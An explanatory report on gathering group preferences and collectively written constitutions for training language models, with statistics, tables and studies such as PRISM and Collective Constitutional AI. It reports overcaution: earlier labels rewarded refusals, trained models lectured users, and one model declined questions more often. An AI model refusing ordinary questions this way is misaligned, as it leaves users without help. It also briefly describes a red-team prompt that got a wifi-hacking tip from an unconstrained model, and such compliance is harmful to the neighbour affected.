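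Most groups have more than one question. Suppose the society has 50 disputed questions and wants separate figures for three subgroups, such as young, middle-aged and older members. Each person answers all 50.

| What the society wants to estimate | Margin of 5 points | Margin of 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| One question, all members together | 385 people, 385 judgements | 97 people, 97 judgements |
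| 50 questions, all members together | 385 people, 19,250 judgements | 97 people, 4,850 judgements |
| 50 questions, each of three subgroups | 1,155 people, 57,750 judgements | 291 people, 14,550 judgements |

At a minute per judgement, the bottom row requires about 960 hours of members' time for the narrow margin and about 240 for the wide one. If members will answer only 20 questions each, the society needs 2,888 people for the narrow margin or 728 for the wide one. Asking 50 questions of three subgroups produces 150 estimates. Each has a 5% chance of missing by more than the stated margin, so seven or eight probably will. Differences between subgroups are even harder to estimate. With 97 people in each group, the difference between young and older members has a margin of about 14 points.

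The society can survey far fewer members if it only needs to know which answer most of them prefer. If 33 of 50 randomly chosen members pick the fund, an evenly divided membership would produce a result that lopsided only about 3% of the time. Fifty people are therefore enough when members clearly lean one way, and the society can save larger samples for close questions.

All of these figures assume a random sample. If the society posts a link and waits for volunteers, the formula covers only chance error and misses the difference between members who click and members who don't. Extra judgements can't replace people either, because a thousand comparisons from ten members only describe those ten in more detail.

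### PRISM

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) is one of the broadest attempts to ask the public what it wants from language models. In late 2023 the researchers recruited 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, through the crowdwork site Prolific. Participants first filled in a survey about their background, values and how they thought a model should behave. The researchers then asked each to hold six conversations with models: two about anything, two about something important to them, and two about something people in their community or country disagree on.

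Up to four of the study's 21 models answered each opening message. The participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", stored as a score from 1 to 100. The conversation then continued with the top-rated model, which wrote two answers at every turn. Ratings contain more information than choices because they show how strongly someone prefers an answer, but two people may use the same slider differently. The dataset has 8,011 conversations and 68,371 rated answers. Participants earned £9 an hour and took 70 minutes on average, so their pay came to roughly £16,000 in total, a small fraction of the half-million dollars that a newcomer may pay a data vendor.

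PRISM's sample is strongest for the UK and the US. According to *PRISM-X* (2026), a follow-up project, each country had a sample of 300 people, matched to the census by age, gender and ethnicity. Three hundred was the smallest pool with a statistical guarantee of representativeness, and it gives a margin of error of just under six percentage points. That left about 900 people for 33 other country studies, or roughly 27 per study. Even a perfectly random sample of 27 has a margin of error of 19 points, so PRISM contains very little evidence about what people in any one of those countries prefer.

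Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that the full PRISM sample leans White, Western and educated, and that everyone in it speaks English. They also found some skew in the two census-matched samples and could correct only part of it. Because participants wrote their own opening messages, only one person judged the answers to each message. Researchers can use PRISM to study how much people's tastes vary, but not to find out how a population divides over a particular question.

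Nearly everyone in the PRISM survey wanted factual, fluent and helpful answers, with average importance scores of 86 to 89 out of 100. The importance of a model reflecting their own values averaged 54, with a very wide spread. But what participants called important in the survey correlated only weakly with the reasons they gave for choosing actual answers. Kirk and colleagues think the particular conversations, the models or the design of the task may explain this weak correlation. Whatever the cause, a group that asks its members what they want in general should also show them some answers.

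### Members can only choose what is on offer

A group can ask plenty of people and still not learn whether they prefer a different norm if every candidate response follows the same one. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, the study behind Meta's Community Alignment dataset, gives the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would like an answer that wishes them strength from their faith, while others would prefer a secular one, such as a reminder that healing takes time. If the model writes only secular candidates, religious users have to pick one of those. Their choices may show that they like short or warm answers, but not that they wanted a mention of faith.

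The society would have this problem with its first question about mourning. If it showed four polite, secular answers to all 20,000 members, there would be no sampling error, but it could still have no evidence that the members wanted something else.

To measure how common the problem is, the researchers ran a survey alongside a test of 21 models. The polling company YouGov recruited nationally representative samples of 3,000 people each in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant saw 20 out of 60 everyday requests, such as "Help me talk to my mom". Roughly 1,000 people per country therefore judged each request, which gives a margin of error of about three percentage points.

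Participants chose among four answers to each request. One was the default answer of Meta's Llama 3.3. The researchers picked the other three by hand so that two took opposite sides on some value and one was balanced. Most requests used one of two contrasts that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel drew from the World Values Survey. One contrast sets traditional values, such as religion, family and deference to authority, against secular-rational values. The other sets survival values, which emphasize economic and physical security, against self-expression values, such as autonomy, tolerance and a say in decisions.

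People within each country differed widely, but the countries looked much alike. Inglehart and Welzel's contrasts separate nations quite well when pollsters ask about God or abortion, and the researchers suspect that everyday, non-political requests explain why their results differed. A general values survey may therefore be a poor guide to what a group's members want from a chatbot.

The models differed much less than the people did. When the models answered the same requests in English, nearly all their scores fell in the secular-rational and self-expression corner. In Hindi, some models moved towards traditional and survival values. Only 41% of the human scores lay within the range of the models' English scores, counting from the lowest model score on each contrast.

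The 41% is best read as evidence that models cover a narrow part of the range of human tastes. It doesn't show that 59% of people disliked what the models wrote, because the main analysis leaves out every case in which a participant chose Llama's default answer. Participants did so in 61% of cases in the United States, 53% in Italy, 51% in France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India, so many people were evidently content with the default. Including those cases moves the human scores towards self-expression, though many people still fall on the survival side, and the traditional and secular-rational sides stay about balanced.

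### Asking for answers that differ

Developers usually produce candidate answers by asking a model the same question several times, with some randomness in the choice of words. When the researchers did this, only 15% of the sets of four answers contained a traditional one, and 30% contained one that expressed survival values. Increasing the randomness did not reliably help, because it varied the wording more than the values.

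The low figures follow from drawing each answer independently. If a single answer has a probability $q$ of being traditional, the probability that a set of $k$ answers contains at least one is

$$1-(1-q)^k.$$

With $k = 4$, a result of 15% corresponds to a $q$ of about 4%. At that rate, a set would need 23 answers to have a 60% chance of including a traditional one, which is more than anyone will read about grief before choosing. The problem is probably worse than this, because $q$ varies between requests and must be close to zero for some.

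The researchers' remedy is negatively correlated sampling, in which each answer makes others of the same kind less likely. They ask one model to write all four answers together, so that each new answer can depend on the earlier ones, with the instruction "Generate four responses that represent diverse values." Although the instruction doesn't mention religion or security, the share of sets with a traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival answer rose from 30% to 53%.

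Suppose the society wants 385 choices in which a traditional answer was available. It would have to collect about 2,570 choices with ordinary sampling, but only about 640 with the new method. Extra labels on otherwise uniform candidates are harmful if the answers happen to differ in length or tone, because the model will learn those differences instead of the society's preferences.

The researchers also tested how the method of producing candidate answers affects training. For about 5,500 opening messages from PRISM, they obtained candidates in three ways: by sampling one Llama model repeatedly, by keeping PRISM's original answers from many models, and by negatively correlated sampling from one Llama model. GPT-4o then judged which answer in each set best expressed a given value. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, trained with DPO after instruction training.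 It gives the share of comparisons in which the trained model expressed the value better than the original model, so 50% means no change.

| Value the training aimed for | One model, sampled independently | PRISM's original answers | Negatively correlated sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 49% | 56% | 81% |
| Secular-rational | 53% | 53% | 70% |
| Survival | 51% | 62% | 81% |
| Self-expression | 68% | 63% | 96% |

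The messages and the labelling method were the same in all three columns, so the improvement came from the candidates. Adding one instruction helped far more than adding 20 models to the pool. Win rates with the new candidates ranged from 55% to 96% across the three fine-tuning methods and two sizes of Llama. Showing the small Llama ten examples in its prompt did not move it towards survival values.

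GPT-4o both labelled the data and graded the results, so the experiment shows only that models can learn GPT-4o's idea of traditional values from varied candidate answers. It did not test whether religious people would like the models' answers. It is still strong evidence against using uniform candidates, because even a perfectly consistent labeller could teach the models very little with them. The researchers consider their evidence for the remedy weaker than their evidence for the problem.

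A group can improve on the general instruction by naming the points its members disagree on. The society could ask for one answer that sends a debtor to the fund, one that suggests a bank loan and one that tells her to speak to her family first. It will still have to write some candidates by hand, since no sampling method will produce a rule that wasn't in the model's training data. Before their main survey, the Meta researchers similarly asked about 200 people in each country to judge some answers and write the ones they would have preferred. They used the results to decide which values to vary.

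### What 233,319 comparisons contain

The researchers then built the Community Alignment dataset with negatively correlated candidates. It contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 paid annotators in the same five countries. These annotators were a separate group from the 15,000 people in the YouGov survey. Two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English, and 44% include the annotator's written explanation of the choice.

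Half of the annotators made 67 comparisons or more. Many comparisons from one person help show what that person likes, but they add less to what we know about a country than the total number of comparisons suggests. The dataset has 2,582 prompts that at least ten people judged, which no earlier preference dataset offered, but a sample of ten people has a margin of error of 31 percentage points. A developer can pool many prompts to learn a general tendency, but would need a bigger panel to learn how Italians divide over a particular answer.

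Recruitment was difficult even at $28 to $90 an hour. The researchers removed more than 350 people who failed quality checks. In India, 69% of the annotators were men. People over 55 had so much trouble with the software that some needed help by video call. Everyone had to know some English, because the instructions were in English and auditors had to read the explanations. In the US sample, about 77% had at least finished college, and left-leaning annotators outnumbered right-leaning ones by nearly two to one. The researchers could select subsets, totaling 2,215 people, that were balanced by age, gender and ethnicity. They could not balance the subsets by education, and they warn against treating them as fully representative.

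An organised community usually has a membership list, so it can draw names at random and telephone the people who don't reply. A crowdwork company can't do this for the population of Brazil.

### Using records of approval

Some groups have recorded their preferences for years without intending to train a model. Reddit, a discussion site made up of themed forums, lets users vote on each other's comments. *ComPO* (Kumar, Park and colleagues, 2024) turned those votes into 1.37 million training pairs from 187 forums on politics, gender, finance, science and history. It counted a comment as preferred if it was posted later than another and still received at least twice as many upvotes. The timing matters because earlier comments have longer to collect votes.

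The researchers put the forum's name in front of each question so that a model could learn, for example, that conservatives and liberals reward different answers about immigration. Pooling the votes without the names would favour whatever the largest forums like. In reward models, which they tried first, the name raised accuracy in predicting the preferred comment only slightly, from 66.1% to 66.2% in science and from 63.3% to 64.5% in gender, where the gain was largest. The gains may be small because the question often reveals the forum, and the researchers suggest the same explanation for the forums that did not improve. Users everywhere may also vote for many of the same things, such as clarity and wit.

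The effect on written answers was clearer. Human annotators and automatic measures both preferred the answers of models trained with the forum's name, and a wrong name made the answers worse. This is consistent with Banerjee and colleagues' finding that preferences inferred from Reddit votes could damage a general assistant, because votes may be a poor guide to helpfulness but still contain some information about what a particular forum likes. The method also needs a lot of votes, since the dataset averages about 7,300 pairs per forum.

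*CommunityBench* (Lin and Wei, 2026) tested whether a model can guess a group's preferences from a description, which could spare the group from collecting records of them. It used 12,149 questions from 6,919 Reddit communities. Each of 17 models received a profile of a community and about four real comments, and had to pick the comment the community had favoured. The best model, DeepSeek-V3, was right 40% of the time, compared with about 25% for random guessing. Models did worse on small communities, and better when they could read members' actual conversations instead of a summary. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so current ones may do better. Votes also depend partly on luck and timing, which limits the achievable score by an unknown amount. Even so, 40% is far too low for a model's guesses to replace asking people.

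Gerard and Volkova (2026), in *Density-Guided Response Optimization*, try to learn a community's norms from the posts it accepts, without asking anyone to compare answers. The signs of acceptance include upvotes, likes and replies. The researchers convert each post into an embedding, a long list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. For a new question, they find the $k$ most similar past questions, with $k$ set at 150, and look at where the replies to them lie. A candidate response with embedding $x$ then gets the score

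$$\log \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert x-x_j\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

where the $x_j$ are the past replies and $\sigma$ sets how quickly a reply's influence fades with distance. A candidate scores highly if many past replies lie near it. The researchers treat the higher-scoring candidate in each pair as the preferred one and train with DPO as usual.

On seven Reddit forums, the score matched users' preferences in 57% to 72% of pairs of comments, compared with 65% to 80% for a reward model trained on labels. It came within two points of the reward model on AskHistorians, where answers are expected to be detailed and sourced, but fell 15 points short on a cooking forum. Gerard and Volkova report that between 50 and 1,450 pairs were enough to reach 95% of the method's best accuracy. But that threshold can be low. On the cooking forum it is 54%, which is barely above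 guessing.

In these tests, the past replies included both those users preferred and those they liked less. The score therefore measures how typical a reply is more than how much anyone approved of it. Typical replies may often be good ones in a forum with a strict house style. But if the society's volunteers had answered questions about grief badly for years, the method would treat their habits as the society's norms. It would also give a low score to an unusually good answer that nobody had thought of.

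Gerard and Volkova developed the method for places where asking for labels could do harm, including support groups for people with eating disorders. In a little over half of comparisons, model judges chose the answers of a model trained with it over those of a model simply trained on the same posts. They warn that accepted posts reflect the people who post, the moderators and anyone organised enough to manipulate the votes, but not members who stay silent or have left. A support group may also have harmful norms, which the method would copy. The researchers conclude that small, divided or fast-changing groups still need explicit human supervision, and many of the groups that would like to avoid labelling fit this description.

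### A hundred thousand pairs per country

The largest country-level models so far use the Meta data. Dey, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *PALMs* (unrelated to the PALMS method of 2021), trained a separate 8-billion-parameter Llama for each of the five countries, using between 92,348 training pairs (France) and 192,696 (India). The 582,675 pairs in total were derived from 233,319 existing human choices, since one choice among four answers produces up to three pairs.

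The researchers also had another model write a reason for each choice, based on theories of personality, culture, values and morality. They compared the models' answers with personality tests, opinion surveys and descriptions of local customs. On average, the full method scored 8.59% higher than the best competing model.

Most of that advantage disappears without the written reasons. Averaged over the five countries, the original Llama scored 0.49 out of 1. Training on the pairs alone raised this to 0.63, and adding the machine-written reasons raised it to 0.69. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a commercial model from Google, scored 0.63 without this training, given only a description of each person's background. Without the reasons, then, training a small model on around 100,000 pairs did no better than prompting a commercial one.

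Dey and colleagues did not vary the number of pairs, so their totals don't show how much data a country needs. Their tests measure how well a model imitates a population's survey answers, not whether people in that population like its advice. The researchers translated all the data into English and acknowledge that using one model per country hides regional, linguistic and economic differences. Those differences may matter more than the national ones, given how similar the five countries' preferences looked in the YouGov survey.

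### What averaging does to a minority

A group may measure its disagreements accurately and then lose them in training. Suppose a share $p$ of members prefers answer A to answer B, and the model initially finds both equally likely. If DPO training runs until it fits the members' choices exactly, the gap between the two implied scores equals $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. Solving for the model's probabilities gives

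$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, the value that Dey and colleagues used, the exponent is ten, and small majorities turn into large ones.

| Members who prefer A | How often the model gives A instead of B |
|---|---|
| 50% | 50% |
| 55% | 88% |
| 60% | 98% |
| 70% | 99.98% |

Real training usually stops short of this point but moves the model towards it. A member of the 45% minority would then get her preferred answer about one time in eight. When A and B are the only possible answers, the model mostly gives the majority's choice, so the word "averaging" is misleading because it suggests a compromise.

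This makes sampling errors more serious. If 55% of the society's members prefer the fund and the society asks 97 of them, there is about a one in six chance that most of the sample will prefer the bank loan. Training would then amplify the minority's preference. With 385 people, the chance falls to about one in 40.

A random sample can give an imprecise picture of a small subgroup. If a tenth of the members belong to a stricter branch of the religion, a random sample of 385 will include about 38 of them, which gives a margin of error of 16 points for their views. The society would have to survey 3,850 members at random to reach about 385 from the branch. It would be much better to sample the branch separately and then reduce its weight in the overall figures. A model's guess is a poor substitute for a survey. Lin and Wei found that models were worst at predicting minority views, and that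 they predicted a community's most popular answer better than its spread of opinion.

Once the society knows that its members disagree, it can train on the majority's answer. Alternatively, it can label each example with the branch it came from, as Kumar and colleagues did with forum names, and let members tell the assistant which branch they belong to. Or it can write a candidate answer that explains both customs, so that members can choose the compromise. Members can also vote on written principles, including one about when the assistant should present more than one view.

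For a few questions, the society shouldn't rely on counting people's preferences. A survey about the woman whose husband hits her would mostly collect the opinions of people who have never been in her position. Even if 70% of them favoured sending her to a mediator, that would be a bad reason to train the assistant to send her to one.

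## Can a collectively written constitution replace preference labels?

The mutual-aid society would have to collect about 4,850 judgements to learn even roughly how its members divide over 50 questions, and it might need thousands more labelled pairs to train a model. A constitution could spare it much of this work. Members would agree on a few dozen written principles, and a language model would use them to compare as many pairs of answers as the training requires. The plan depends on the model applying the principles as the members would.

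### How Constitutional AI works

Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, introduced the method in 2022. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, wanted to train a harmless assistant without paying people to label harmful answers. They began with a model that had learned only to be helpful, so it often did what harmful prompts asked. They wrote 16 short principles about harm and used them in a loop:

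1. The model answers a red-team prompt. When a user wants to hack into a neighbour's wifi, for example, it recommends an app.
2. The researchers draw a principle at random and ask the model to criticise its answer by it. The model replies that the hack would invade the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal.
3. They ask the model to rewrite the answer. The new version advises against the hack and mentions the legal risk.
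4. They repeat steps 2 and 3 with newly drawn principles until they have four revisions.

The researchers then fine-tuned a base model on the revisions, along with ordinary helpful answers to keep it useful. The model's criticisms were often inaccurate or overstated, but the revised answers were generally less harmful. Skipping the criticism made little difference in large models.

The second stage replaces the human labels. The fine-tuned model generates two answers to each red-team prompt. The researchers then give another model the prompt, both answers and a principle, such as an instruction to choose what a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say. They record the probabilities that this model assigns to the replies "A" and "B". If these are 0.6 and 0.2, the label gives A a 75% preference, since 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. These graded labels worked much better than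 all-or-nothing ones. The rest of the training, with a reward model and reinforcement learning, resembles InstructGPT's.

The model produced 182,831 harmlessness comparisons in this way. People would have needed about 3,000 hours to make them at a minute each. Crowdworkers who talked to the finished models found them less harmful than equally helpful models trained on human harmlessness labels.

That comparison slightly favors the constitution. The human labels came from an earlier project, whose workers had picked the more harmless answer and so rewarded replies like "I can't answer that". For the final tests, the researchers told workers to prefer answers that engage with the question. Human labels collected under that instruction might have closed the gap. But this is also a good reason to use a constitution, because a developer who changes its mind can edit a few sentences and have the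 model relabel everything. When overtrained models started to lecture users or assure them that they were valued and cared for, Bai and colleagues rewrote the principles to discourage overreaction, which seemed to help.

The researchers had picked their principles ad hoc, and they thought a larger group of people should eventually rewrite them.

### A thousand Americans vote on principles

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, tried this. They recruited 1,002 US adults, chosen to represent the population by age, gender, income and region. They excluded people unfamiliar with generative AI, because such participants had caused problems in a pilot.

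The participants used Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on one another's short statements. The researchers supplied the first 21 statements, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's existing constitution. Participants had to cast 30 votes before adding statements of their own. Altogether they contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

The researchers removed about three-quarters of the statements as duplicate, nonsensical, abusive or off-topic, which left 275. Some of these decisions required judgement, such as dropping "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model had no means of reporting anything. An assistant that can send email could report it, so a group repeating the exercise now might well keep the statement.

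To choose among the 275, the researchers used a measure called group-aware consensus. Polis places people with similar voting records close together on a map and divides the map into clusters, which in this case produced two opinion groups. The consensus score of a statement $s$ is the product of the agreement rates in all the groups $G$:

$$\mathrm{GAC}(s)=\prod_{g\in G}P(\text{agree}\mid g,s).$$

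The researchers selected statements in descending order of score until they had 95 distinct ideas, which put the cut-off at 0.723. The invented statements below show how the formula works.

| Agreement in group 1 | Agreement in group 2 | Group-aware consensus | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% | 0.72 | Just misses the cut-off |
| 86% | 86% | 0.74 | Kept |
| 99% | 50% | 0.50 | Dropped |

If the first group makes up three-quarters of the participants, the last statement has 87% support overall but still fails, because half of the smaller group doesn't agree with it. Since no agreement rate can exceed 100%, a statement needs at least 72.3% agreement in every group to pass. The score also depends on how many groups the software finds. With two groups, 85% agreement in each is just about enough, but with five groups, each would need 94%.

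The researchers chose the number 95 because they wanted a text about as long as Anthropic's existing constitution, which contained 95 distinct ideas, so that their training method would work without changes. The choice matters because the median score was 0.70, which put many statements close to the cutoff. The 275 statements received an average of at most 139 votes each. If those votes were split evenly between the groups and 85% of each group agreed, the score would have a margin of error of about ±0.10. Another thousand Americans would probably have produced a noticeably different list near the bottom.

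Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, sees a kind of majority rule in this process, because the chosen principles also govern the model when people who rejected them use it. The formula is stricter than a simple majority vote and protects a minority from rules it strongly dislikes, but it gives the minority no way to get a rule of its own. Suppose the stricter branch of the society wants mourners to avoid music for 40 days. If 90% of the branch and 10% of the other members support the statement, it scores 0.09. A constitution written this way will contain what everyone shares and leave out most of what makes a subgroup distinctive. The branch would have a better chance with a principle that both sides can accept, such as one telling the assistant to follow a branch's customs when a member mentions belonging to it.

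### What the public's principles changed

The researchers merged similar statements and turned them into instructions, so that "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". About half of the ideas also appeared in Anthropic's own constitution. The public's version put more weight on objectivity, impartiality and access for people with disabilities, and more often described good behaviour than bad.

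The researchers then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions.

| Measure | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge and language (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, rated by people (Elo) | 6 ± 9 | 8 ± 9 |
| Harmlessness, rated by people (Elo) | 0 ± 9 | 22 ± 9 |
| Social bias (BBQ) | Lower on all nine dimensions | Higher on all nine dimensions |

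In Elo, a rating system from chess, a 22-point lead means winning about 53% of comparisons. The difference in harmlessness was only just statistically significant, and the researchers treat the two models as equivalent on both human ratings.

The clearest benefit is the reduction in bias. The test measures whether a model falls back on a stereotype when it has too little information to answer a question. Bias fell most on questions about disability, which fits the public's interest in accessibility. Part of the improvement may come from the public model being more willing to decline questions. It declined to give a view more often on a separate test of political opinions, and a model that readily declines will also avoid many stereotypes.

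That political test compares a model's answers with those of American survey respondents, from very conservative to very liberal. The two models were similar in how well they reflected each group relative to the others. The public model's answers were two to three percentage points less representative of every group, which the researchers attribute to its refusals. So asking a representative sample of Americans for principles did not produce a model with more representative opinions. But the participants had asked for an impartial assistant, and a model that declines to give opinions reasonably fits that request.

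The models' replies also differed in ways that matched the texts. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained the evidence that it was real, while the other model refused to answer. But two of the researchers wrote these prompts to bring out differences, so the examples don't show how often the models differed in ordinary use.

Huang and colleagues did not directly measure whether either model followed its constitution. They tested capability, bias, political opinion and general quality, and a model could do well on all of these while failing to follow half of its principles. They call for better measures of adherence.

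### What the public did not supply

The text is the easiest part to obtain. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude under a Creative Commons licence that lets anyone copy, change and reuse it. The society could start from that document and rewrite the passages relevant to family, death and debt.

Both models in the collective experiment started from Anthropic's pretrained model and learned helpfulness from its human feedback data. Bai and colleagues had used 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness in the original experiment, so the constitution replaced only the harmlessness labels there too. A group that starts from a finished open-weight assistant inherits most of this work.

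Anthropic also supplied the harmful prompts. In the original experiment, people wrote 42,496 of the red-team prompts and a model generated another 140,335 from examples. Huang and colleagues trained both models on the same harmful prompts and later thought that prompts tailored to the public's principles might have worked better.

They are very likely right. Suppose the society adopts the principle "Choose the response that tells members about the interest-free fund before any commercial loan" and trains on prompts about robbery, drugs and racial insults. Neither answer in any pair will mention a loan, so the labels can't teach the principle. A borrowed set of red-team prompts is therefore a poor match for a constitution about everyday life. For each principle, the society would have to write or generate prompts about the situations it covers, with candidate responses that differ on that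 principle, as it would for human labelling.

Participants also never saw how a model would behave under the statements they were voting on. They didn't discuss the statements or say which ones mattered most. The researchers left the model to resolve conflicts between principles, and they acknowledge that such trade-offs need much more human input. Many of the society's difficult cases are conflicts of this kind. Its members may all agree that families should try a mediator first and that the assistant should keep people safe, but to help a woman whose husband hits her, the assistant needs a ranking of those two principles.

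### Who interprets the principles?

A constitution of a few pages can't settle every question, so the model has to fill in the rest. Caputo compares the model to a judge applying a statute. The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart argued that a rule has a core of clear meaning and a fringe of cases that its wording doesn't settle. Judges can turn to precedents for those cases, but a model given only a vague principle will fall back on what the words usually mean in its training data, which is hard to know in advance.

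Under the society's rule, families should see a mediator unless someone is in danger. A husband who hits his wife is a clear case of danger, while one who controls all the money and reads her messages is a borderline case. The judging model may well treat the second case as dangerous because a lot of modern writing on domestic abuse does, but some of the elders may not. The model's reading is arguably better, but relying on it means that the people who wrote the rule didn't decide the question, even though the members may believe they did.

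How detailed a constitution must be depends on the norm. Caputo describes an Anthropic experiment in which a constitution with a single principle, roughly to do what is good for humanity, produced fairly harmless models. More specific principles gave the developers finer control. Most models' training data includes enough about poisoning and racism for them to apply a vague rule against harm, but the constitution would have to spell out a society's own mourning rules.

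Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *C3AI*, tested which principles a model follows. They gathered 185 principles from earlier constitutions, public statements and psychology, then had a Llama model with 8 billion parameters use each one to choose between pairs of answers that people had already judged. The model's choices matched the human ones 57.8% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Positive wording, such as "most reliable", had 27% higher odds of a match than negative wording, such as "least unreliable". For a principle with a 55% match rate, that amounts to about six percentage points.

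The researchers then fine-tuned a similar Llama on the 58 principles in Anthropic's constitution. For each principle, a model judge compared answers from the tuned and untuned versions and picked the one that fitted the principle better. The tuned model won 45.5% of these comparisons on average, so by this measure it followed the constitution slightly worse than the untuned version. It did best on principles such as avoiding aggression (62.7%) and being careful with medical advice (62.0%), and badly on putting humanity first (24.7%) and universal equality (28.7%).

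Negatively worded principles seem easier to train into a model, even though positively worded ones agreed better with people's choices before training. Eight of the ten principles the model followed best were negatively worded, and eight of the ten it followed worst were positively worded. But the lowest-scoring principle, on ethical sensitivity, was negatively worded.

Kyrychenko and colleagues suspect that models handle clear rules about actions better than abstract ideals. The training data may also explain the result. All 11,230 training conversations came from a dataset about harmlessness, and the researchers chose between its existing answers without rewriting them. Paired answers of this kind often differ in how aggressive they are, but seldom in how much they benefit humanity. The judge was also weak, as the 57.8% suggests, and a better one might have found more obedience to the constitution.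 Still, the result is a reason for groups not to assume that training will make a model follow whatever principles they write.

The constitution did improve behaviour on standard safety tests. The model's score for resisting attempts to bypass its safeguards rose from 0.447 to 0.580, and to 0.679 when the researchers trained on only 15 of the 58 principles, chosen with a statistical method that removes redundant ones. Bai and colleagues had likewise found that using more principles did not noticeably reduce harm. The society shouldn't worry much about the length of its constitution, but it should check each principle separately.

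### Letting members set goals and specialists write rules

One way to leave less to the model is to ask the public about goals and have specialists translate them into precise rules. Konya, Ovadya and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Alignment*, argue that people who vote on a model's answers mix up what they want to happen with what they think an answer will cause. If two people both want someone in a crisis to survive but disagree about what the assistant should tell that person, a vote on the answers would make it look as if they had different goals.

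The researchers tried their approach on questions about mental health. About 300 Americans discussed what an assistant should achieve, and GPT-4 drafted objectives from the statements with the broadest support. Seven mental-health experts improved the drafts, and about 300 other people voted on the result. Support for the final sets of objectives ranged from 96% to 98%, and was at least 92% in every group when the population was divided by age, religion, party and several other traits. An earlier project that asked the public about a complete policy on the same subject reached 76% support.

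The experts then wrote between 9 and 27 rules for each of three kinds of question and estimated how much every rule would help with the objectives. A model judge, GPT-4o, rated how well an answer followed each rule, from −1 to 1. The overall score is the average of these ratings $a_r$, weighted by the experts' estimates $w_r$:

$$\text{score}=\frac{\sum_r w_r a_r}{\sum_r w_r}.$$

If an answer fully follows a rule with a weight of 0.5 and breaks one with a weight of 0.25, it scores (0.5 − 0.25)/0.75, or about 0.33. On 65 test answers, these scores correlated closely with the experts' verdicts ($r$ = 0.841). With so few answers, the true correlation could plausibly be between 0.75 and 0.90.

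This is evidence that a judging model can apply a text as its writers intended, and it is better evidence than the collective experiment offers. But Konya and colleagues did not train a model on the scores, so we don't know whether a model would learn the rules. Support was nearly unanimous partly because few people oppose preventing suicide and partly because experts had refined the objectives before the vote. If the question had been whether a debtor should tell her family first, people might well have disagreed about the goal itself.

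The method moves power from the model to the specialists, which the society may or may not want. Its members could vote that nobody should lose a home over a debt and that nobody should have to face danger alone. Its loan officers and a domestic violence worker could then write rules that a model can check, such as "give the helpline number first if a message mentions threats or a fear of going home."

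Collections of decided cases could also leave less room for interpretation. Caputo describes a University of Washington project in which experts and members of the public judge possible answers to specific situations, so that a model can reason from them as a lawyer reasons from precedent. The team had not yet used its cases to train a language model when Caputo wrote. For the society, a case would be much like a preference label with a reason attached. If each of 30 principles needs five cases to clarify it, members will have to agree on 150 cases. That is far fewer than the thousands of labels they would otherwise collect, but members still have to judge particular answers.

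### Starting from people's rankings

OpenAI worked in the opposite direction, from judgements to text. The company already had a Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, and wanted to know where the public disagreed with it. For *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four answers per prompt, for 5 to 20 prompts each, and explained their choices. About a third lived in the United States, and all could read English. One answer to each prompt came from GPT-4o, and the researchers generated the other three to cover different realistic opinions, so participants could choose between positions as well as styles.

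The researchers then had a reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. People agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% figure reflects both the text and one model's interpretation of it, so it doesn't measure public approval of the text alone. OpenAI acknowledges that a different model might rank the answers differently. It also notes that this model had earlier been trained on human preference data, so some of the agreement may come from that training.

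The researchers tried two methods of turning the disagreements into amendments. In the first, a model looked for patterns, proposed changes and tested whether they improved agreement. In the second, a researcher read the participants' reasons and proposed changes. The automated method was easier to scale but missed some things the researcher noticed, including that participants would want the assistant to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent.

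OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some of the proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest, partly because of risks that participants had not considered, such as large-scale political manipulation. The company did not ask the participants whether the final proposals reflected what they meant. A community could do this fairly easily by sending each amended principle, with two or three example answers, to the members whose complaints had prompted it.

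### Small open models

Bai and colleagues used a model with 52 billion parameters for their main results, but a community will often need to use a smaller one. Zhang (2025), in *Constitution or Collapse?*, repeated the procedure on Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. The model criticised and revised its own answers, and GPT-4o chose the better answer in each of about 5,000 pairs used for DPO training. The share of harmful prompts that succeeded fell from 71% to 42%.

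The model also became worse at conversation. Its average score on a general test fell from 6.05 to 5.46 out of 10, mostly because its second replies scored a full point lower. Some answers ended in a loop of polite goodbyes. Zhang traced this to rows of repeated emojis in the model's own revisions, which it had learned to imitate. Zhang concludes that the ability to self-improve emerges only in larger models. Testing a single model can't establish that, and a simple filter for repeated text might have prevented the loops.

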